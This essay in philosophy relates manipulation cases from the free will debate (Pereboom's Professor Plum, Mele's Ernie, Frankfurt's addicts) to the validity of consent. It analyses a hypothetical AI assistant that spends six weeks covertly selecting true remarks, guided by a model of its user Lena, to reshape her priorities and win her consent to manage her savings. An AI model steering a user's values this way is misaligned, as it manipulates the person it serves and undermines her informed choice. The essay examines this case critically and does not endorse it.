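# Manipulation arguments from the free will debate and consent shaped by AI

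## What is a manipulated agent, and why does the idea bear on consent?

In the philosophy of free will, a manipulated agent is a person who acts on values or reasoning that someone else covertly produced. Philosophers call thought experiments about such people manipulation cases, and the best-known ones are far-fetched. In Derk Pereboom's, neuroscientists push Professor Plum into selfish reasoning just before he decides to kill. In Alfred Mele's, psychologists replace gentle Sally's values while she sleeps. Plum and Sally both think coherently and do what they want to do, yet many readers hesitate to blame them. That hesitation has contributed to a long debate about whether anyone is responsible for anything. It also bears on consent, because a person's agreement usually permits others to do what would otherwise be impermissible, and one may wonder whether it still does when the party who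 wanted the agreement also shaped the reasons for it.

### Free will and determinism

The free will debate begins with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons to think determinism threatens free will. The first concerns alternatives. A voter choosing between two candidates assumes that she can vote for either, but if only one future is possible, only one vote was open to her. The second concerns the source of actions. Picking up a cup of coffee is something a person does, while her heartbeat just happens in her. But if conditions before her birth guaranteed that she would pick up the cup, she hardly seems to be the ultimate source of that action. Incompatibilists conclude that free will and moral responsibility cannot exist if determinism is true, while compatibilists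 hold that they can. Some compatibilists argue that a determined person could still have done otherwise in the sense that matters, and others argue that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

A person is morally responsible for an action if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001) opens with the example of a bystander at a car accident, who may deserve praise for pulling a child from the burning car or blame for not phoning for help. Free will and responsibility are different notions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against conflating them, though it acknowledges that many recent writers define compatibilism as a claim about responsibility.

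Philosophers use manipulation cases to argue against compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the common form of the argument. It has two premises: a manipulated agent is not responsible for what he does, and nothing relevant to responsibility separates him from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. It concludes that ordinary people in such a world are not responsible either. A compatibilist can reject the first premise and accept that the manipulated agent is responsible (the hard-line reply), or grant that he is not responsible and name a relevant difference between him and ordinary people (the soft-line reply). De Marco and Cyr report a standing worry about soft-line replies, which is that an opponent can probably devise a new case without whatever difference the compatibilist names.

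### What consent does

Taking someone's money is theft without their consent, but an investment or a gift with it, as The Ethics Centre points out. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) describes this power as magical because a person can remove a barrier to what others may do with just a nod. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes it more soberly as releasing people from duties. Kiener (2022) holds that valid consent creates only narrow permissibility, which means that an act does not wrong a particular person. The act may still be impermissible all things considered. If I give you my savings, you do not wrong me by taking them, though you may wrong my creditors.

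Consent is valid when it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The usual conditions are that the person is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. According to *Flawed Consent*, the words "I hereby consent" are neither necessary nor sufficient. A patient who silently holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe has consented, but a person who says the words at gunpoint has not given valid consent.

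Competence is the ability to make the particular decision at hand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains. A competent person who chooses freely may still not know what she is agreeing to, so *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that she must also understand what she authorises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three legal standards for what a patient must be told: whatever professionals customarily disclose, whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, or whatever this patient would find relevant given her own idea of a good life. Lies about relevant matters violate the disclosure requirement under any of these standards, and so does deceit without lying, as when a doctor states a grim prognosis in Latin that the patient cannot follow.

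Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced. On the usual philosophical definition, one person coerces another by threatening to leave her seriously worse off if she refuses. Bioethicists often say that offers so alluring that they cloud judgement also make consent involuntary, although philosophers who have examined the idea suspect that this happens less often than feared. Some influences fit neither category. A doctor might put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a report to make the whole sound more hopeful. She has said nothing false and threatened nobody, and the entry leaves open how far such mild manipulation invalidates consent.

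The conditions for consent are also stricter in some settings than in others. Surgeons have a legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the patient has understood it, while parties to most commercial transactions do not. Philosophers disagree about whether the ultimate purpose of consent is protection, autonomy or something else. But as a rough pattern, according to the Stanford entry, the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of the intervention, with how much the decision depends on contested values, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and works without supervision.

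### Global and ordinary manipulation

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they rarely mean the kind done to Plum and Sally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the term "global manipulation" for the kind typically found in the free will literature, in which all or most of a person's mental states are programmed or reprogrammed by supernatural intervention, neural engineering or brainwashing. In the entry's example of ordinary manipulation, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another, and his reasons have failed to persuade her. He might make her feel guilty about her plan, nag her, or let her see that he will sulk. He might also play up the advantages of what he wants and dwell on whatever she fears about the alternative. The boundary between global and ordinary manipulation is not sharp,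 since even Plum's neuroscientists alter only his reasoning before a single decision.

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, points to a difference in the relationship between the two parties. Scientists who steer a man through a chip in his brain manipulate him much as an engineer manipulates a machine's controls. It would be odd to call them manipulative people, because they are not dealing with him as one person deals with another. Irving is manipulative in that everyday sense. Todd also suspects that ordinary manipulation draws on special knowledge of its target. Suppose a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, because he earns a dollar for each car that arrives there. He has duped them, but "manipulated" seems the wrong word, because he relied only on the general fact that people trust directions. Todd offers this as a conjecture, and borderline cases would be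 easy to find, but it will matter for any system that has a great deal of information about the person it is talking to.

If global manipulation takes away all of its victim's freedom, ordinary manipulation might take away some. The Stanford entry on manipulation raises this possibility and, as of its March 2026 revision, still says that few people have explored the connection. It names Todd's article as one of two exceptions, though Todd largely discusses everyday influence and the free will debate in separate halves. There are signs that the two fields are starting to interact more. In *Digital Humanism, Digital Nudging and the Scientific Basis of Free Will*, Braganza and Schultz (2026) argue that digital nudging is reviving old free will debates because technology keeps revealing ways to influence people without their full awareness and control.

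A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence on a choice, such as placing the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, with the uncomfortable consequence that designers can count on people to guide themselves, by their own good reasoning, toward the designers' ends. This kind of influence leaves the person's judgement working and makes use of it, which is not quite true of rewriting someone's mind or guilt-tripping them.

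### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system that needs a person's permission to act can gain by getting that person to give it. Suppose an assistant may move money or sign contracts only when its user agrees. The user's agreement becomes a step toward completing whatever task the assistant is pursuing, and daily conversation gives it a way to secure that agreement. This can happen even if its developers did not intend it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. The report adds that AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, may pose greater risks of manipulation. Telling good influence from bad is no easier with AI than among humans.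 In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent nudges a person to stand up. The nudge supports her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same nudge may be exploitative manipulation if the agent's main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules. The paper finds that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish support, persuasion and manipulation in such systems.

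### Lena's case

Lena, a hypothetical person, has savings and an AI assistant that can read her accounts and answer questions about them. It may not manage the money without her permission, which she has never given. With money, she cares most about control. She wants to know where her savings are and to decide where they go. She also values convenience, but much less.

For six weeks the assistant talks with Lena, often about money. Everything it tells her is true. One evening it mentions how many hours she spent on her accounts last year. Another time it brings up a transfer she forgot and what the delay cost her in interest. These facts bear on the decision, and a thoughtful friend might have raised any of them. But the assistant selects each remark because a model of Lena, built from her past behaviour, predicts that it will help lead to a yes. It leaves out equally true remarks that would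 have strengthened her attachment to control, and she does not know how it chooses.

Then it asks for her consent, stating accurately what it would be allowed to do, what the risks and costs are, and how she can withdraw. Lena signs. By now she values ease more than control, and she can say why: money is there to serve the rest of her life, and she would rather have her evenings back. She endorses the choice and says she would sign again. Nobody has threatened, nagged or bribed her. Her savings may also do well under the arrangement.

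The assistant is the requester, the person or system that asks for consent and would act on it. Lena's reasons are engineered reasons, meaning that she holds them because another agent selected or produced them to secure a decision that agent had chosen. Her case differs from Sally's because every step of the change passed through her own judgement and she could have resisted any of it. But it is not quite the same as Tonya's either, because the change affected the order of her values, not just a single choice, and the assistant relied on the detailed knowledge of its target that Todd associates with manipulation.

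On a normal reading, Lena passes all the tests for valid consent. She is competent, she agreed without coercion, and she knew the terms. There is some room for argument about whether she was told enough. If she should be told whatever she would find relevant, then six weeks earlier, when she cared so much about control, she might well have wanted to know how the assistant picked its remarks.

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that consent can be less than fully effective because of how the preferences behind it formed, even if they are genuine and the person endorses them on reflection. If you offer me an ornament because your family punished you, as a child, whenever you wanted anything for yourself, Pettigrew thinks I do some wrong in accepting it, though less than if I had threatened you. His explanation depends on how much room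 the process left for a person's own agency, and whether it left her the resources to use that room, including access to other ways of thinking. Outside influence alone can't explain the wrong, because nearly all preferences have outside influences. Pettigrew contrasts the ornament case with that of Holt, who has a child only under unjust social pressure and then comes to value parenthood by attending closely to what raising a child is like. He considers Holt's later consent to a second child fully effective.

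Pettigrew writes about preferences produced by unjust social pressure. Lena was under no such pressure, so his verdicts do not apply directly to her, but his diagnosis is still useful, partly because it gives reasons on both sides. Lena came to her new priorities as Holt did, by attending to real features of the thing she was choosing. But unlike Holt, she had her attention directed throughout by a party that sought a particular answer and kept the considerations that might have held her back out of the conversation.

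Whether this agreement is Lena's own is a separate question from whether the assistant may act on it. Someone could think that the decision is entirely Lena's, and that she could fairly be praised or blamed for it, while also thinking that a requester that produced the agreement in this way wrongs her by relying on it.

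## Does Pereboom's four-case argument leave any consent standing?

The four-case argument begins with neuroscientists secretly causing a man's decision and ends with an ordinary man deciding in a deterministic world. The cause of the decision becomes more familiar at each step, and Pereboom argues that no step makes the man responsible. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) counts it among the most influential manipulation arguments against compatibilism. It may also threaten consent. Pereboom's wider position, hard incompatibilism, is that nobody has the kind of free will that the strongest sort of responsibility requires. *Hard incompatibilism and the participant attitude* (Coates, 2018) argues that if this is true, we cannot make sense of the significance of consent. One can also leave responsibility aside and build a similar sequence for consent itself, starting with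 a brain implant that makes Lena sign and ending with the everyday influences behind most signatures.

### Professor Plum, four times

In every case Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and only the source of his selfish reasoning differs. In Case 1, as Pereboom describes it in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button, knowing that it will make his reasoning strongly egoistic and that this reasoning will deterministically lead him to decide to kill White. He would not have killed her if they had left him alone.

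In Case 2 the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically often, though not always, and they do not intervene once he is grown. They intend him to decide to kill in exactly these circumstances. In the wording Coates quotes, the neural process behind the decision is the same as in Case 1, so Plum differs between the two cases only in his history.

In Case 3, Plum's family and community take the place of the neuroscientists. They train him rigorously when he is too young to prevent or alter the training, and it leads deterministically to the murder. In Case 4, he grows up under normal circumstances in a deterministic world. He is exactly as egoistic as before, and his reasoning and background circumstances again lead him to kill.

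In the 2001 version of Case 1, which Matheson quotes, the neuroscientists created Plum and, whenever they manipulated him, directly produced his every state from moment to moment. Kristin Mickelson, then writing as Demetriou, objected that someone manipulated this way is not an agent at all when he acts. Pereboom later reduced the manipulation to a single intervention. Matheson thinks this change weakened the argument and was unnecessary.

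For the argument to work, Plum must have everything that compatibilists say a responsible person needs. Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, lists five conditions that Pereboom takes from the compatibilist literature. Plum meets all of them in all four cases:

- He acts in character, because his reasoning is frequently egoistic and sometimes strongly so.
- No irresistible desire drives him.
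- His desire to kill White fits his second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. This is Harry Frankfurt's condition.
- His reasoning is responsive to reasons. If his reasons had been different in certain ways, the same kind of reasoning would have led him to spare White.
- He can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them, and he usually does so when the selfish reasons are weaker.

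None of these conditions concerns how Plum came to be the way he is. Some compatibilists add conditions that do, and Matheson notes that Pereboom argues separately that Plum meets those too.

### Testing the steps

Mickelson divides the argument into a counterexample, a generalisation and an explanation. The generalisation applies the standard two-premise argument to Plum:

1. Plum in Case 1 is neither free nor responsible when he kills White.
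2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility separates his action from what any normal human being does in a deterministic world.
3. So no normal human being in a deterministic world ever acts freely.

The first premise rests entirely on how people react to Case 1, so it matters whether they are reacting to the case as Pereboom describes it. John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist, worried that readers may picture Plum as driven by something irresistible, even though the description rules this out. Pereboom replies with a hypothetical example. Suppose the neuroscientists calculate that the weakest egoism that will guarantee Plum's decision to kill White is 15 "egoistic strength units", and they induce exactly 15 because extra units are expensive. If a fine journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, it would have taken 16 units to make him kill. There are therefore nearby situations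 in which Plum reasons just as egoistically but spares White.

Eddy Nahmias raised a subtler worry. People may assume that if Plum had initially been more altruistic, the neuroscientists would have increased the dose, since manipulators tend to be determined to get what they want. In Case 4, nothing would compensate for Plum's greater altruism. Pereboom responds by stipulating that the technology cannot induce more than 15 units. He anticipates that this may make some readers less confident that Plum is innocent, and reminds them that the neuroscientists still calculated correctly that 15 would be enough. Nahmias's worry seems to have some force, because people may be responding partly to a manipulator's persistence, which is absent from an ordinary deterministic world.

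Most disputes about the second premise are over which change in the sequence makes Plum responsible. Soft-liners must identify one. Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, challenges them to find a principled difference between any two neighbouring cases.

Fischer holds that Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1. On the theory he developed with Mark Ravizza, responsible people must own the reasoning process that leads them to act, and Fischer thinks a direct intervention just before the decision prevents this. Pereboom replies that people still own their reasoning under many passing influences. A bad smell can make them judge others more harshly, and news that the home team lost may lead them to behave badly. He argues that if pressing the button stopped Plum from owning his reasoning, any momentary outside influence would do the same, and compatibilists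 would have to excuse much ordinary bad behaviour.

Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, draws the line in the same place for a different reason. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrap may keep it from breaking when it falls. Metaphysicians say that the wrap masks the fragility. Handcuffs can likewise mask a paramedic's ability to save a patient, and nobody would blame him for failing unless he had put the handcuffs on himself. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons, and that this explains his innocence better than determinism does. Determinism is not a mask, since a glass can be fragile even if the past and the laws of nature entail that it never breaks. Masking also comes in degrees. Stress partly masks the judgement of a man who snaps at someone, which may be why we blame him less.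 Turyn can therefore treat everyday influences as similar to the button but weaker.

But anyone who draws the line here still has to deal with Case 2. Mickelson reports that Pereboom is willing to start from Case 2 if Case 1 fails, and many people feel that a man whom neuroscientists programmed to commit a murder is not to blame for it either.

A compatibilist might instead say that other people manipulate Plum in the first three cases and nobody does in the fourth. Pereboom replies, in a passage that Matheson quotes, by imagining a machine that forms spontaneously, without a designer, and induces the same states in Plum. If Plum is still not responsible, the neuroscientists' intentions did not excuse him. A compatibilist could add that machines undermine responsibility too, but Pereboom regards this condition as ad hoc because its only merit is that it gives compatibilists the result they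 want.

In the last step of the argument, Pereboom argues that the best explanation of Plum's innocence in the first three cases is that his action results from a deterministic process that traces back to factors beyond his control. His action in Case 4 results from such a process too. Matheson thinks the argument doesn't need this step, because if there are no relevant differences between the cases, Plum's innocence already carries over to Case 4. But the choice of explanation affects what we learn from the argument. Mickelson and Neil Levy suspect that the real threat is constitutive luck, the luck involved in being the sort of person one is, which would make free action impossible whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic.

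### The goddess and the zygote

Alfred Mele's zygote case involves no interference with an existing person. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state and laws of her deterministic universe, so she can work out which zygote to create in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who thirty years later performs the action that brings the event about. De Marco and Cyr point out that Diana has finished her work before Ernie is born. If manipulation excuses people by bypassing their capacities, it cannot excuse Ernie, because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana acted. As far as his abilities go, he is like anyone else in a deterministic world.

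Ernie's case therefore makes the second premise easier to defend than Plum's Case 1 does, but the first premise may be harder to defend. Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible in Case 1 but is prepared to call him responsible in Case 2, which has the same structure as Ernie's case. Patrick Todd argues that incompatibilists need only show that Ernie is less blameworthy than he would otherwise be, because he thinks compatibilism is already false if determinism would reduce everyone's blameworthiness in the same way. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney both reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blameworthiness without accepting that it eliminates it. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias object to the story itself, arguing that even in a deterministic world an agent like Diana could not perfectly predict what Ernie will do.

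### Starting from the other end

On the hard line, Plum is responsible even in Case 1. Frankfurt takes this line about nearly all manipulation cases, because he thinks only what goes on in a person's head around the time of action matters. Most people find this hard to accept, so hard-liners usually try to explain away the intuition that Plum is not responsible. De Marco and Cyr collect several attempts. One is that we focus so much on blaming the neuroscientists that we mistakenly excuse Plum. Mele responds to that kind of suggestion by making Diana "stark raving mad", so that there is nobody else to blame. Fischer suggests instead that people notice Plum's lack of autonomy and wrongly conclude that he lacks responsibility too. Fischer's explanation would be a problem for anyone who hopes to save consent by taking the hard line, since many writers on consent think that its point is to protect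 autonomy.

Michael McKenna replies by running the sequence in reverse, starting with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He argues that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should at least be agnostic. Pereboom holds that there are no relevant differences between the cases, and if he is right, the inquirer should also be agnostic about Case 3, then Case 2, and finally Case 1. McKenna supports this with examples of real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, who report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled. He also suggests that our intuitions evolved along with our ordinary practices, and so would not be decisive in settings as alien as Case 1.

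Pereboom's account of what manipulation arguments are for answers this. According to Pereboom, most people come to the free will debate already assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame, and learning about determinism makes them only somewhat less sure of it, if at all. He thinks they have not faced up to what determinism implies. Case 1 is meant to make the implications vivid, and it could not do so if people were entitled to give priority to their intuitions about ordinary cases. Still, he doesn't think the argument compels anyone, and he would not call a compatibilist irrational for having different intuitions.

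This looks like a standoff. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, a verdict on Case 1 can be extended to Case 4, or the reverse, and each side starts with the case where its own verdict is easiest to accept. Moore argues that McKenna's reply and a more recent one by Sofia Jeppsson fail because they rely too heavily on how things look to the agent. Even if that is correct, it removes only one reason for starting with Case 4.

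The intuition about manipulated agents also seems to hold when determinism is false. Mele describes a woman whom De Marco and Cyr call Paru. She is as gentle as Sally until manipulators replace her values, and the next day she thinks about killing one of her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Until she decides, the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or lose consciousness. She chooses to kill Peter. Most people who excuse Sally would presumably excuse Paru too, and determinism can't be their reason for excusing Paru.

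Paru is most troubling for libertarians, incompatibilists who believe that people sometimes act freely. They cannot use Plum against compatibilists so easily if a similar case seems to refute their own view. Matt King and Stephen Kearns turn the point into dilemmas. In Kearns's version, either the manipulation itself undermines Plum's responsibility or it doesn't. If it does, Plum differs from ordinary people in a relevant way. If it doesn't, there should be equally persuasive cases of determined agents whom nobody has manipulated, but the cases Kearns tries to construct do not produce the intuition that the agent isn't responsible. Pereboom is less exposed than libertarians because he thinks the plausible kinds of indeterminism would not make us responsible either. The objection is also harder to apply to Ernie. De Marco and Cyr know of only one indeterministic case in which the manipulator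 does all her work before the victim's birth, and they think a convincing one is hard to construct.

### Four versions of Lena

One can build the same kind of sequence for consent. In each version Lena signs, endorses her choice and passes the usual tests for valid consent.

| Step | Plum | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists make his reasoning more selfish just before he decides. | A brain implant makes ease matter more to her just before she signs. |
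| 2 | Neuroscientists program him at the start of his life. | A system shapes her from birth so that she will one day prefer ease to control and sign. |
| 3 | His family and community train him. | The assistant talks with her for six weeks, choosing true remarks that it predicts will lead to a yes. |
| 4 | He grows up normally in a deterministic world. | Ordinary upbringing and advertising leave her preferring ease. |

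If the implant makes Lena's consent invalid, and no relevant difference separates any version from the next, then her consent is also invalid when it results from an ordinary upbringing, and so is everyone else's. Surgeons would wrong all their patients, and accepting a gift would mean taking property without the owner's valid consent. An incompatibilist may accept that nobody deserves blame, but it is much harder to believe that nobody has ever validly consented to routine medical treatment.

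The argument can also start from the ordinary case and work back to the manipulated one, as McKenna's does. Ordinary people validly consent all the time, so if there are no relevant differences between the cases, Lena validly consents even when the implant tips her decision. This goes further than McKenna, who starts out agnostic about the ordinary case and extends only that agnosticism to the manipulated one. But few of us are agnostic about ordinary consent, and agnosticism would be of little use to the assistant, since it must either move the money or leave it alone.

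Neither argument gives a reason to single out the AI. If invalidity carries forward, Lena's six weeks of conversation with the assistant are no worse than her childhood. If validity carries backward, the conversations are no better than the implant, but both are acceptable. Only a relevant difference somewhere in the sequence could justify treating the assistant's influence as a special problem.

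There is good reason to think such a difference exists. These three claims cannot all be true: the implant invalidates consent, ordinary consent is valid, and nothing relevant separates the two. Most people are surer of the first two than of the third. The soft line is therefore easier to defend here than in the free will debate, where an incompatibilist can deny that ordinary people in a deterministic world are responsible. The difference also doesn't have to appear all at once between two neighbouring cases, since many small changes, none of them decisive, could add up to one that matters.

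Whether Lena's consent stands depends on which difference matters. If the trouble with the implant is that it changes her priorities without going through her own judgement, her consent after the conversations may stand, because she could assess and reject every remark. The second version is then a problem for this explanation, because a system that shapes someone from birth may have no mature judgement to bypass, just as Diana had none to bypass in Ernie. If the trouble is instead that a party who wanted a yes produced Lena's reasons, the conversations undermine her consent as the implant does. Some advertising may do so too, so the fourth version is not as free of manipulation as Plum's. Advertisers also choose what to mention with a particular decision in mind, though an ordinary advertisement does not adapt to Lena over six weeks.

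Nahmias's worry about Plum suggests another difference that might matter between the assistant and Lena's upbringing. If Lena had shrugged off the remark about the forgotten transfer, the assistant would have tried something else. Her upbringing had no such fallback. A critic could say that this persistence is what troubles us about the assistant. Pereboom's remedy of capping the technology would change Lena's case, because the assistant secures her agreement by adjusting to her.

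It might also matter who relies on the consent. De Marco and Cyr describe an argument in which Todd replaces Diana with God, who creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones. It seems odd for anyone to blame Ernie, and odder still for God to do so, so Todd concludes that Ernie is not blameworthy. King objects that Ernie's not being blameworthy would explain why nobody may blame him, but not what is especially wrong with God doing so. Similarly, Lena's agreement could be good enough for a bank that had no part in producing it, while giving the assistant no permission at all.

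### What sceptics about responsibility can keep

If Pereboom is right about Plum, he has shown that Plum lacks responsibility in a specific sense, which he calls basic desert. People are responsible in this sense if they deserve blame or praise just because they did something while understanding its moral status, whatever the consequences of blaming or praising them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* reports that other sceptics, including Galen Strawson, Neil Levy and Bruce Waller, also deny this kind of responsibility. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes Pereboom as an optimist who thinks that rational deliberation, morality and a sense of meaning in life can survive without basic desert.

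Blame also survives, in a reduced form. For Pereboom, to blame someone is to protest against conduct that one takes to be immoral. The protest is justified because it can protect people, repair relationships or improve the wrongdoer's character. He adds that an act that is harmless by itself can still be part of immoral conduct because of the reasons behind it. That fits Lena's case rather well. Nobody could object to an assistant mentioning a forgotten transfer, but one might protest against a company that built the assistant to choose such remarks to get a signature, and the protest would not imply that anyone deserves to suffer.

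Pereboom also keeps an objection to using people. He discusses it in connection with punishment, where a state that punishes one person to deter others may be using that person merely as a means to the safety of others. He bases the objection on rights to life, liberty and physical security, not on what the person deserves. These rights could support a complaint about the implant, which tampers with Lena's brain, but they less obviously support one about the six weeks of conversation. Pereboom thinks a state may impose fines to deter crime, provided they leave people able to live reasonably well, so his objection does not straightforwardly protect Lena's savings. A sceptic who thinks the assistant wrongs her needs to say more about which right it violates.

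Obligation is harder to save, and consent depends on it if Dougherty is right that consenting means releasing someone from a duty. Pereboom concedes that determinism would threaten moral obligation as well as blame. Telling a man that he ought not to have done something implies that he could have refrained, and if determinism is true, perhaps he couldn't. We can still use a weaker "ought" to recommend a way of acting as morally valuable without demanding it. For example, we can tell a man who cannot control his abusive behaviour that it ought to stop, and telling him may help to stop it. In friendships, Pereboom thinks, care and the commitments that come with it can serve nearly all the purposes of obligations.

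Coates considers a similar repair for promises: perhaps a promise would no longer oblige me to do what I said, but would make doing it good or worthwhile. One could say the same of consent. Lena's yes would not lift a duty from the assistant, but it would change whether managing her money is a good thing to do. Coates grants that this might be close enough to the power we ordinarily think we have. He then asks why our choices could not also make blame a good or fitting response to what we do. If they can, the sceptic's position is hard to distinguish from some forms of compatibilism. Otherwise, it is curious that our choices can make an action good but can't make blame good or fitting.

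A sceptic can also accept that consent matters even when the person who gives it is not responsible for giving it. Coates treats this as an unwelcome conclusion that sceptics may have to accept, and he warns those who would rather look for a relevant difference. If they find one that protects our ordinary practices from a manipulation argument, compatibilists can probably use it to defend responsibility against the argument about Plum. This seems too quick in the case of consent. Whether Lena's yes permits the assistant to move her money is a separate question from whether she would deserve to suffer for a foolish decision. A fact about how the assistant obtained the yes could settle the first question without bearing on the second.

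## Is consent a person's own if they fully endorse their reasons?

On a structural theory, six weeks of conversation can make Lena's agreement less her own only by affecting her state of mind when she signs. If she fully endorses her reasons at that point, it doesn't matter who supplied them. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, uses an analogy to explain how historical and structural theorists disagree. Historical theorists think responsibility is like being a sunburn, which depends on what caused the burn, while structural theorists think it is like being round, which doesn't depend on how a thing got its shape. Compatibilists who hold a structural theory are also called nonhistorical compatibilists, and Harry Frankfurt is among the least compromising of them.

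### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from second-order desires, the desires about desires that came up among Plum's conditions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. Someone can want to have such a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, but have no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt is mainly interested in the stronger case, in which someone wants a particular desire to move him to act. He calls this a second-order volition, and he calls a creature that has none a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons. An adult can be one too, even if he reasons well about how to get what he wants, as long as he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

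Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical condition, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, which makes that desire more truly his own. Frankfurt calls this identification. Because of it, the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore his craving if it faded.

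The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, and may be responsible for taking it, because he also wants the craving to move him. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that somebody else deliberately turned this man into an addict. Both may then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. Frankfurt compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same time, when either switch alone would turn on the light. On this view, if the assistant is the kind of thing that can be responsible, it could be fully responsible for Lena's signature without reducing her responsibility.

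In his later work, Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and nothing in her opposes it at any higher level. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he thinks such a person has as much freedom as we can conceive. She need not have struggled or reflected to become wholehearted. Most of us identify with most of what goes on in our minds without noticing.

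### Wanting and valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, also looks for harmony within a person, but between what she values and what moves her. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing at all in favour of doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they lead her to judgements about what to do, all things considered. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on those judgements.

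Watson does not treat a value as suspect just because it came from outside the person. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it after she stops seeing any reason to stay married. Her aversion is then not one of her values, because she no longer agrees with it, but it would be if she did.

He does allow that a strong desire, like alcohol, can sway a person's judgement while it lasts. A drunk man's enthusiasm for a business venture may be poor evidence of his values if he thinks it a bad idea before and afterwards. Lena's preference for ease seems different, because it has grown over six weeks and she would sign again.

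### The case for ignoring history

In a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, which McKenna quotes, Frankfurt writes that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then for his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got to be that way." He applies this to deliberate manipulators as well as natural causes. In his view, even if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is responsible for the choices the new character leads him to make.

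There is a good deal to be said for the view that consent is a person's own if they fully endorse their reasons, though it sounds extreme. Nobody chooses their starting values. Aristotle thought we are partly responsible for our characters because our own voluntary actions helped to form them, but the earliest of those actions must have come from a character we did not form. Frankfurt argues that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them now, whether or not they produced them. McKenna adds that most of us could not discard our deeper values at will. He says it isn't up to him at this moment how much he cares about his wife's welfare. If values were our own only when we had chosen them or could easily give them up, very few would be our own.

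McKenna also imagines a god who creates a thirty-year-old woman, Suzie Instant, all at once. She has the abilities and values of an ordinary adult, and false memories of developing those values over many years. The god also creates Suzie Normal, who starts as a zygote, grows up in the usual way, and at thirty is exactly like Suzie Instant. The two women face the same choice and make it for the same reasons. A compatibilist can hardly deny that Suzie Normal is responsible, and McKenna finds it arbitrary to treat Suzie Instant differently just because she acquired her values in a moment instead of over thirty years. I find this fairly persuasive about Suzie Instant, but unlike Lena, she had no earlier values for anyone to displace.

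Real people have earlier values and sometimes lose them suddenly, as McKenna's new parents and religious converts do. Suppose a man who has lived for his career finds, a month after his daughter's birth, that he barely cares about promotion. It would be odd to tell him that his new priorities belong to someone else. He may not have reasoned his way to them. Frankfurt thinks that children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love doesn't usually come from noticing the children's value. According to De Marco and Cyr, McKenna regards cases like these as the closest a compatibilist can come to direct intuitive support for the hard line. The cases show that a person's choices can still be his own after a radical change he didn't control, but not that it would make no difference if his employer's rival had arranged the change.

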